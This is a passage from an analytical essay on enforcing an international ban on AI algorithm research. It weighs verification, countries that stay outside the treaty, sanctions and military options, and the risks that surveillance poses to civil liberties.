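Supporters of the ban argue that it is necessary, without claiming that it could be fully enforced. Scher and colleagues think there is plenty of room for better algorithms, since humans learn from far less data than AI models do. They hope to keep the ban narrow enough to do little harm outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

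Scher remains uncertain how well verification would work, but AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors in laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane leaving a runway. That is plausible for large runs in known buildings, but it doesn't apply to an experiment on eight chips at home.

Barnett supports preserving governments' ability to restrain AI, and he lists 15 ways they could lose it. One is the failure of research restrictions, which he thinks would be difficult to reverse. This failure could result directly from political problems, since states might refuse international verification or be unwilling to punish violators. Barnett considers both problems reversible, because governments can change their minds. But any better algorithms discovered in the meantime would remain, so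 strict enforcement later could not make up for years of neglect.

Rival countries can agree to intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear sites under the START treaties. Leaders who feared AI enough to halt their own programmes would probably also be willing to act against countries that continued. That is less likely for small experiments, because a leader might threaten force over a giant data centre but not over a paper about optimisers.

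Sanderson and colleagues are sceptical, noting that governments seldom monitor or steer research on algorithms, partly because they worry about harming innovation and lack people able to supervise it. Testing the general abilities of finished models instead would also be hard, since experts don't agree on how to measure those abilities or where to set limits. Sanderson and colleagues still conclude that regulators must find ways to anticipate and perhaps guide research on algorithms.

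Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so weak enforcement would penalise them and help their less careful rivals. Similarly, the people who continued their research under a leaky ban would tend to be those who least respected the rules. But they would have lost their funding, most of their chips and many of their colleagues, and inspectors would check the code of any large legal training run for new methods. This objection is strongest if one of the less careful rivals is a government.

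*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that governments could verify a pause at all and argues that knowledge, once it has spread, "cannot be uninvented". It gives an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and said that people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue in rival systems. The article favors controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead. Its point about the spread of knowledge is a strong argument against trying to recall old methods, but a research ban mainly aims to prevent new ones.

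How much surveillance would be needed also depends on how much the ban slows progress. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued in a 2023 essay that an indefinite pause would probably require a very powerful global authority, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms would keep making dangerous AI easier to build. Scher and colleagues see the research ban as a way to avoid monitoring ordinary computers. They could be right if the ban slowed progress as much as it does in the model when k is 1, and the rules on chips might then stay the same for generations. If k is 0.25, governments would have to monitor both researchers and home computers within a few decades.

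### Countries that stay outside

Research in a country that hasn't joined the treaty would be legal, so people there could work openly, hire staff and publish. If countries with 10% of the world's research effort stayed out, total effort could not fall below 10%, however well the others enforced the ban. China had 28% of the authors in the 2022 conference sample. If it stayed out with that same share of total research effort and everyone else stopped completely, a tenfold gain would take 7.5 years if k is 1 and four years if k is 0.5. This is one reason the treaty's drafters treat Chinese membership as essential.

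Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) predicts that a pause would push the least safety-conscious researchers to work for laboratories in other countries, which some could do remotely. It also predicts that illegal laboratories would appear within the participating countries and use hardware abroad.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, accepts much of this. It warns that even a few researchers who moved abroad could greatly help a foreign programme, and that members might secretly send their own research abroad. Better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel out its advantage in computing, though the team thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

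It proposes persuading as many countries as possible to join the treaty and hindering those that refuse. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that refused would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. The treaty would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so an American who helped a banned project in a non-member country would risk arrest. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-member countries and pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for others to hire.

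The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record with such methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits it with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. According to the draft's notes, a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a large thermonuclear war. If that is right, an AI treaty with the same record would be a failure.

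For this reason, the draft treaty allows increasingly forceful responses to credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally begin with sanctions, asset freezes or visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. A strike on a data centre could stop a training run but could not recall a method that researchers in a non-member country had already posted online. Economic pressure and the loss of chips would probably do more against small-scale research, because they could slow many groups at once.

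### The price of enforcement

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their plan. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak secrets. The loss of scientific freedom would depend on how broadly officials interpreted the ban. A cautious university might forbid any work that resembled restricted research, even if the treaty allowed it.

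A government can threaten long prison terms without monitoring anyone, but the evidence suggests that they deter relatively little. A higher chance of being caught should deter more, but catching people who work with a few chips at home would require more informants, searches and monitoring of private computers. The measures most likely to reduce the last few per cent of research would therefore intrude most on people who had done nothing wrong.

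Scher warns that governments could also abuse those powers to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. A state that tracked researchers' jobs, interviewed them and monitored their devices could use the same records against dissidents. A vague definition of restricted research would make abuse easier, since officials could accuse almost any machine-learning expert of breaking the law. Scher considers whistleblower channels fairly safe from abuse but thinks some other measures would need extremely careful design. Even officials with good intentions could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly.

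Scher and colleagues reply that having no ban carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, perhaps one to ten people could hold unprecedented power. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. To anyone who doubts that, the new police powers would do definite harm to prevent a speculative danger. Existing surveillance is also weak evidence that more would be harmless.

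The drafters suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Transparency would be difficult in the cases where it mattered most, because an open trial could confirm that a banned method worked, just as the *Progressive* case confirmed some of Morland's guesses. If the trial were secret, the public could not tell whether the defendant had found a dangerous algorithm or had only displeased the government.
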